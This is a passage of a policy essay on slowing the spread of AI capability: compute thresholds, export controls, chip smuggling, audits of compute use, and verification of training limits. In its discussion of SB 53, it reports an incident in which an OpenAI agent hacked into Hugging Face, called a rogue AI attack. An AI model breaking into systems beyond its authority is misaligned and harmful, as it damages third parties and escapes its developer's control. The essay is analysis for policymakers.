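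A critic of weak containment has to show that the delay would be too short to be useful, or that securing it would do too much harm. Kapoor and Narayanan try to show this in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They think nonproliferation can delay public access by a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to hosted ones, which could give officials permanent power over what people may build and publish. They want an especially strong justification for measures that take effect before any harm has occurred, burden people other than the wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking.

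This is a serious objection to long delays, but they accept that short ones can help. They write that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might be useful in the short run. They therefore disagree with supporters of weak containment about how much delay is worthwhile and what should be given up for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has a practical weakness. It requires action from far more people than nonproliferation does, and the US government has done little to organise it. But resilience still helps when only some of them act. For example, a hospital that repairs its software is safer even if other hospitals do nothing.

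Koonin's agenda also includes some weak containment, though he doesn't use the term. He wants companies to secure their model weights and an international ban on AI that designs biological weapons, to keep that capability rare. He opposes regulation that slows Western developers more than others, which he calls "strategic abdication".

That objection applies to weak containment as well, but its strength depends on whom the limit slows. Guarding model weights slows thieves and rival states and burdens the developer relatively little. A limit on training mainly slows the developers that obey it, and a government that adopts one alone risks its rivals catching up before they join.

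## How AI use and AI capability spread

AI use and AI capability spread separately. A hospital that subscribes to a chatbot uses AI, but it can't build a chatbot, and it loses access if the company closes its account. A group that has a model's weights, or can train its own model, has the capability itself. How soon rivals catch up with a developer that obeys a limit depends on how this capability spreads.

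*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. In each case, use spread quickly to ordinary people while production stayed concentrated, because producing at a large scale is cheaper. A government therefore has to deal with an enormous number of users to limit use, but only a few producers to limit new capabilities, at least at first.

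### Adoption so far

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from about 100 million in November 2023. Alphabet said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, compared with 650 million a year earlier. The two figures can't be added, since many people use both products. Business adoption is harder to count, because a survey can record a company as "using AI" whether one employee uses a chatbot or the company has reorganised its work around AI.

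AI rules have not visibly slowed this growth, but few were designed to. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses, the American state laws apply to developers, and China's approval process affects which chatbots people use more than whether they use one. The growth figures are therefore weak evidence of what a rule aimed at use could achieve.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

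Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban as a natural experiment. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They compared the change among users in Italy with the change among the others over the same days, which cancels out anything that affected all three countries equally.

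The study's preferred measure was releases, the finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. The difference was not significant over the next three working days. Broader measures of activity did not fall significantly at any point.

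Italians looked for ways round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than they would have been without the ban, according to an estimate based on other EU countries. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymising network, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers' output had fallen because they were busy restoring their access.

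The 50% figure shouldn't be quoted on its own, because the same economists later replaced the paper. The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers over 36,000 users in four countries and finds no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work in the first four working days of the ban, though Italians resolved fewer reported faults and requests. Less experienced programmers became more productive, perhaps because they had been relying on ChatGPT answers that they couldn't tell were wrong. The new paper repeats the evidence of circumvention unchanged.

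A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached a different result. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week ban, during it, and for four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and novices' productivity fell the most. Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short a window because software development repeats cycles of design, coding and testing. The disagreement about novices remains unresolved.

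If Bonabi and colleagues are right that developers produced less for a month, then not all of them had restored their access within days, and the ban worked better than the rush for VPNs suggests. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices, so a company may have complied while its staff got round the ban at home. None of these studies measured ChatGPT use directly, but together they suggest that the ban only weakly contained use while it lasted. It did rather well as regulation, since it made OpenAI address the authority's complaints within a month.

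The same ban would be less effective now. In 2023 the authority only had to block a service run by one company. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, and blocking a website doesn't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

### Where rules do slow adoption

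Rules slow adoption most where users could lose a licence or be sued. In the United States, a company generally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to sell software that diagnoses disease from medical scans. The hospital must then decide whether to trust the software, and a doctor who follows a bad recommendation may have to defend that decision in court. These steps take time even when the software works. The agency has still authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, so the rules have delayed and filtered adoption without preventing it.

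Patients can also get around these rules by describing the same symptoms to a general chatbot that no regulator has approved for diagnosis, so the rules cover a hospital's use of AI much better than a patient's.

Driverless taxis are easier to control because they are visible and need permits. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors gave up the taxi business the following year, while its competitor Waymo kept its permits and expanded. The state could stop Cruise's cars because they had to drive on public roads, but General Motors was free to keep developing the software.

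### Why more developers can build the same model

The ability to build AI spreads partly because better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. The hardware available at the time converts this money into *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and the algorithms convert the operations into performance, *p*:

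*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. As they do, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

Suppose a model acquires a dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain level. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first. A mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual does too, though by then the largest developer is far ahead of both. The dangerous ability will therefore reach everyone even if the largest developer always stays ahead.

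Pilz and colleagues then relax some of their assumptions. Leading developers have been increasing their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. They also keep their best algorithms secret, so new methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. OpenAI, for example, published the architecture, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

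The gap narrows when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and the leaders have had almost nothing to gain since then. Some dangerous abilities may also have a ceiling. If a model can already help someone make a lethal pathogen, a better one may not be much more dangerous.

### The arithmetic of cheaper training

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly algorithms improve. It uses results from 38 benchmarks to place models on a single capability scale. It then measures how much capability rises with training compute alone within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with its own fixed recipe. It attributes the rest of the progress in frontier models to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold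 a year.

At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 (10^26 ÷ 6) in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 36) in two years. Because of this access effect, a legal threshold set at 10^26 would no longer cover it. The performance effect is that a developer still using 10^26 operations in two years could build a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 today.

Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar increase about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the sixfold estimate, this means the cost of training falls by a factor of 7.8 each year. A training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $13 million in a year and $1.6 million in two.

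The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because the three Llama families imply such different relationships between compute and capability. The table compares their central estimate with an older threefold estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses, and with the twentyfold rate implied by the Llama 3.1 family alone. Ho and colleagues are somewhat suspicious of the twentyfold rate.

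| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Operations needed now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Twentyfold | 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

These figures also describe progress among the best models, so a follower who doesn't know the leaders' methods may need much more compute than the table suggests.

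Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score with a trained model falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Cheaper answers don't help anyone train a frontier model, but they let people who already have access to one use it far more. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, an attacker with an open-weight model could make about thirteen times as many attempts for the same money after a year.

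### Routes that avoid the cost of training

A developer trying to catch up with the leader can learn from published research how to train a model, but it still needs chips and engineers. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, saves more work because the developer has less to discover about how to produce such answers. The leader can close accounts it suspects of distillation, but it has to distinguish them from the accounts of customers who simply ask a lot of questions.

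Someone who downloads an open-weight model or steals an unpublished one pays nothing for training and needs only enough computing power to run it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A stolen model would probably reach fewer people than a published one, at least initially, because a state that stole it would have good reasons to keep it to itself. But the thief gets the leading developer's current model without waiting for training to become cheaper.

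### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers can measure fairly directly how quickly AI capability spreads through open-weight models. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed model it is catching up with. From 2023 to October 2025, the average had been three months.

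The real lag may be longer, both because the companies have unreleased models and because public tests may understate it. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on public ones but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to what it can do on an unfamiliar problem.

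The lag also depends on the ability in question:

| Ability | Published | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so the lag has shortened on its tests. But a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI's July figure is for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged the same model significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. A lag of the same length also means a larger difference in ability than it used to, because the top score on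 Epoch AI's capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

### What a delay is worth

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models gives defenders less time to prepare. How much that time helps depends on how quickly they work.

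Suppose a new model can break into 1,000 hospitals, and an equally capable model will be free to download in six months. A rule delays that release by another six months. If 80 hospitals repair their systems each month, 520 are still exposed after six months but only 40 after twelve, so the rule protects 480. If ten hospitals do so each month, the rule protects only 60. If none do, all 1,000 are exposed whenever the downloadable model appears.

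A six-month delay that nobody uses still has some value, because attacks start later. But the model's benefits also come later. If the model is as useful to doctors as it is to criminals, an unused delay could easily do more harm than good.

Defenders can also lose time through their own procedures. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Delaying the availability of such models for longer would help, but so would shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, which requires no limit on AI.

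Keeping models closed can also deprive defenders of useful tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has AI engineers on its staff and most hospitals don't.

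In some fields, even a well-used delay may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Defenders would then do better to spend the time restricting the other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment.

Defenders can't prepare for a dangerous AI ability until they know about it. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may miss such an ability unless they test for it rigorously, and a company may use a model internally for months before announcing it. If the company told the relevant authorities as soon as it found the ability, hospitals and software makers would have those months to prepare, and no developer would have to slow down.

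## Computing power as a point of control

Early warning of a dangerous ability depends on the developer that finds it. A government that wants to act sooner, or against a developer that keeps quiet, needs control over something the developer can't do without. Developers need skilled people, data, training methods and computing power, and only computing power is made up of objects that officials can count. People can email a training method abroad, and anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, but a chip can be in only one place at a time, and a large training run needs a great many chips. A hundred thousand advanced chips, with their cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, roughly the average demand of a hundred thousand American homes.

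Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, though Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds to print the circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China has its own supply chain, centred on Huawei's designs and the manufacturer SMIC, but it relies on older machines.

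*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global system for pausing large training runs, with controls on the manufacture, distribution and use of chips. Controls at the factory are the easiest to enforce because there are so few factories, but they don't affect chips already sold. They also restrict more than training, since the same chip can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

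### What the legal thresholds count

Existing AI laws use computing power thresholds to decide which models deserve attention, not to limit computing power itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the thresholds as triggers for reporting, testing and incident monitoring. The case for them, set out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that larger training runs have produced more capable models, which can do more harm.

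The two best-known thresholds differ in size and in other ways. The California column follows the statutory text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| What counts | Computing meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | The original training run, plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer |
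| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer may contest this | The model becomes a "frontier model" and its developer a "frontier developer" |
| Who can change it | The European Commission, without a new law | The state legislature |

A floating-point operation is a calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. Chips can also run AI models on whole numbers. California's law counts those operations too, so a developer cannot escape it by changing number format. The law also adds the computing used to retrain a base model to the original total, so a later version can exceed the threshold even if no single training run did.

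The EU also counts the computing used when a developer has a strong model write training material for a new one. California's definition doesn't mention this computing, so a model distilled in this way may count as much smaller there.

Until recently, researchers mostly worried that fixed thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

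### Anthropic's disclosure

The opposite problem emerged in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably fewer. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so Anthropic did not reach them by leaving out a stage that California counts.

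The California law probably still covers Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. Epoch AI's list of such models in May 2026 included none of Anthropic's. But McCandlish spoke only of "most" Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, took about 3 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for either.

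Keeping a company covered by the law has a limited effect, because many of the law's duties apply to particular models. A large developer's safety framework has to cover its frontier models, and the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations triggers neither duty, however capable it is.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed this gap. OpenAI is on Epoch AI's list because of GPT-4.5, yet SB 53 did not cover what its agent did. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law and its vetoed predecessor, considers the narrower scope a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

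McCandlish blames the omission on the compute threshold, but that may be only part of the explanation. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. With a lower threshold and the same definitions, OpenAI might still not have had to report the attack.

Anthropic has recommended a 10^25 threshold since June. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible than most lobbying, although outsiders cannot check this efficiency claim while the other companies keep their figures secret.

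California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates to the state's compute threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the law's definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets these criteria better than any direct measure of danger does.

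*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that early decisions, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The choice of companies also matters in New York and Illinois, which have enacted similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The EU is in a better position because a model trained with well under 10^26 operations can still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the AI Office can designate some models that fall below it.

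### What the disclosure means for a treaty

The damage is greater for proposed treaties that would limit training worldwide. Inspectors would have to find every cluster of chips large enough for a forbidden run, and a run that needs less compute can use a smaller cluster. The figures below assume chips with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second that run at 40% of that speed for 100 days and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

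| Size of training run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | About 29,000 | About 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | About 2,900 | About 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | About 290 | About 0.4 megawatts |

A computing facility that draws 40 megawatts is a conspicuous industrial site, one that draws 4 megawatts is an ordinary commercial data centre, and one that draws 0.4 megawatts would fit in part of an office building. A treaty could set its limit low enough to cover efficiently trained frontier models, but inspectors would then have far more buildings to watch.

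backslashN thinks this is very bad news for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that plan, countries publish their algorithmic discoveries, which is supposed to be safe because inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less computing power than the plan assumed, an unmonitored cluster becomes dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier and the pause would have to be shorter.

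Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods of 2026 cut the requirement to a third. An equally capable model would still need 10^26 operations, and inspectors looking for clusters large enough to train it would catch it. Both inputs are guesses, and further savings would soon make the result out of date. If requirements fell sixfold in a year, which is one central estimate, the 29,000 chips in the table would become about 4,800. A treaty limit could therefore delay the most dangerous abilities, but governments would have to lower it often.

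### Rules that rely on a proxy

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model is because compute is easier to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when a proxy doesn't match what lawmakers care about. A rule is overinclusive if it covers cases that don't matter and underinclusive if it misses cases that do.

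Some error in a rule is usually worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely". The error becomes a problem when technology changes or somebody exploits the gap between the rule and its purpose.

In 1992 the US Congress regulated digital home recording, assuming that everyone would soon own a digital tape recorder. The law's definition of a digital recording left out music stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law didn't cover the device, and acknowledged that this reading would largely destroy the law. The technology had changed, as it has with training compute, without anyone setting out to evade the law.

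The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 went wrong in the other way. It banned countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit, so it was never legally "in orbit". The United States extended its early-warning systems to detect such missiles, and in 1979 the two countries agreed to ban them explicitly.

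Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* suggests that compute thresholds may push companies toward more efficient but less transparent models, or toward countries with laxer rules. The first effect is probably small, since companies already save a great deal of money by training efficiently. The article also objects that biased or unreliable models cause harm far below any threshold, which is true but a weak objection to a law aimed at catastrophes.

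*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends using technical proxies sparingly and regulating uses and their effects. This approach suits hiring software better than it suits a model that a company uses only to build its successor.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep the proxy but have experts lower the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. The experts would have needed figures they didn't have, since even well-informed outsiders had overestimated how much compute Claude models needed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues more generally that regulators need ways to notice when a measure is losing its value. For compute, a simple way would be to require large companies to report confidentially how much they used for every strong model, including those below the threshold.

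### Export controls as an experiment

The United States has tried to use chips as a point of control since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted exports of their own chipmaking machines. The stated aim of the US restrictions was to limit China's military use of AI. Their effect on Chinese developers is the best available evidence of what a chip limit can do.

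The first version of the US export controls also relied on a flawed proxy, covering only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connection to other chips. Nvidia cut the connection speed and sold Chinese customers the H800, which could process almost as fast as the banned chip. The government closed this loophole a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought large numbers of H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for the final training run of its V3 model, which surprised American investors in January 2025.

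The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 allowed case-by-case licences for such chips and limited how many could go to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The Chinese government has also discouraged some purchases, partly to help Chinese chip makers.

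#### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how poorly the US government can trace chips after the first sale. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A cluster of 140,000 chips like those in the table above could complete a 10^26 run in about three weeks, but smuggled chips more likely end up scattered among many buyers.

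Chinese companies have also got round the controls without smuggling, by renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, where the chips never enter China and the export rules were much looser.

#### Two readings of the result

Those who think the controls failed can point out that Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by months, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on British cyber tests within half a year. Four years of restrictions have not produced the gap of several years that some supporters hoped for. The shortage of chips may even have led Chinese engineers to make better use of each one.

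Supporters reply that Chinese models should be compared with what Chinese companies would have built if they could have bought chips freely, which nobody can observe. The developers' accounts suggest that the shortage limits them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. Distillation from American models may also hide some of the shortage's effect.

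The effect of the controls is hard to measure because the rules changed repeatedly, many chips reached China before or in spite of them, and there is no way to observe how China would have progressed without restrictions. Still, the evidence rules out strong containment of frontier capability, though it is compatible with a delay.

Anthropic's disclosure helps explain why the strong version failed. If fewer than 10^26 operations can produce a frontier model, a country with tens of thousands of good chips has enough for the training run. The shortage may matter more for running experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models, and serving millions of customers requires additional chips. Controls may therefore limit how many ideas Chinese companies can test, and how many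 people can use their best models, more than they limit the quality of the best model.

Chips would still be useful in a negotiation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The threat weakens as China's own chips improve, and is less credible from a government that earns a share of the sales.

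### Checking what the chips are doing

An agreement to limit training also needs a way to check whether the other party is complying. Koonin's claim that inspectors would have nothing to find is mostly true if they must work from outside the site, using satellite pictures and electricity records. The proposals for verification, however, are for cases where the developer has agreed to let inspectors in.

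#### Workload logs

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November, propose accounts for computing power much like a company's financial accounts. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the user, the type of chip and, where relevant, the model, code and data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers. "Capabilities" work covers anything that helps to make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. The rest includes serving customers, checking for misuse, and other research. Idle chips get their own entry.
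3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something other than capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In one example, the company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, and another 2% for serving customers in ways that feed back into training. Unlike satellite images, the logs could be used to check whether a company had kept a promise to cut its capabilities work.

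Dean and Larsen think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under such a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. It could run forbidden work on somebody else's chips or label it as something harmless. They estimate that additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure.

Six per cent is impressive for an audit, but if it means 6% of all the company's computing, a developer with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000. At the 40% efficiency assumed above, those chips would complete a 10^26 run in about seven weeks. The audit could confirm that a company had greatly reduced its research, but it couldn't by itself rule out one secret frontier model.

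Deciding what counts as capabilities research may cause more disputes than adding up the computing power it uses. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They note that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but would also discourage safety research. Reinforcement learning makes classification harder because much of it consists of a model answering questions and attempting tasks, which on a chip looks much like serving customers. An auditor therefore has to see whether the answers are later used for training, which Dean and Larsen's logs would record.

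Nobody has run the full scheme yet. Anthropic took a first step by publishing a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR's researchers also saw internal data on training compute during their autumn study. Neither exercise tested whether auditors could catch a company trying to deceive them.

#### Chip registries and locked hardware

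A company's logs don't cover chips it doesn't admit to owning. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory through every later sale, combined with identity checks on buyers. If a thousand chips were not where their owner said they were, inspectors would know to investigate.

A registry wouldn't show what a chip was computing. It would also struggle to include chips sold before it began, and it would miss chips made in any country that refused to join, which today mainly means those from China's own manufacturers. No such global registry exists. The smuggling estimates suggest that one would have revealed many missing chips, since the number the current system loses track of isn't known even to within a factor of ten.

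Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and build limits into the hardware. A chip might stop working after a set number of operations unless it received a new licence, or connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips, which would make large training runs impractical. These limits would take effect without an inspector having to find a violation first. But they acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, aren't ready, and a state that physically held the chips would have years to look for a way round them.

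#### Inspectors on site

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* calls for inspectors to work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres. They could question employees about their work and examine the equipment by hand. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing.

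The comparison works for a declared site, where inspectors could count the chips, check the logs against the electricity meter and ask engineers what the largest jobs were for. It works less well for an undeclared site, because inspectors may not know it exists. Monitoring only the leading AI companies would also leave out probably more than half of the world's AI computing power, which belongs to cloud companies, other businesses and governments.

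Bank examiners and the embedded evaluators at Anthropic are partial precedents for inspection within one country, but rival states have no comparable experience of inspecting each other's AI work. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western specialists, was still exploring what such cooperation could and couldn't achieve. Each government would worry that inspectors might learn its companies' methods or the location of military work. Nuclear inspectors face the same suspicion, but a rival can use a stolen training method immediately, which it usually can't do with a glimpse of a reactor.

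Contrary to Koonin's claim, a government could verify with fair confidence that a cooperative rival had stopped using its largest data centres for frontier research. But finding 2,900 undeclared chips in a four-megawatt building would require purchase records, intelligence work or an employee willing to talk.

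## Technologies whose spread was limited

Spies and defectors have exposed secret weapons programmes, some in states that had promised to have none. Even so, several technologies have spread much less than people once expected. Most are cases of weak containment, but a few come close to strong containment.

### Nuclear weapons

The number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown far more slowly than President John F. Kennedy feared. When four countries had them, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, lists nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan,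 Israel and North Korea. But Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen without one, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what policy achieved.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main instrument for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Under its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must pursue disarmament talks in good faith. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that nobody diverts material from civil uses to weapons. In return, they have a right to civil nuclear technology and to other members' help with it. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that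 extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The United States also applied its own pressure. The historian Francis Gavin lists security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action among its methods, and notes that it used them on friends as well as enemies. Bell et al. (2023) judge these methods successful taken together, but point out that they can work against each other. For example, helping a country with civil nuclear technology gives Washington influence over that country's programme but also spreads knowledge useful for a bomb.

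*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) reports that 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Sixteen or seventeen launched one (two published summaries of the paper differ), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) describes how it secretly dismantled seven devices by 1991 and then invited inspectors in. They could account for its uranium, but South Africa had already destroyed most of the weapons' parts and records. A promise to delete an AI model's weights would be even harder to check, because a single hidden copy would break it.

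CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that statistical studies have reached different results on how much of this record the treaty explains. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one.

#### Iraq's undeclared plants

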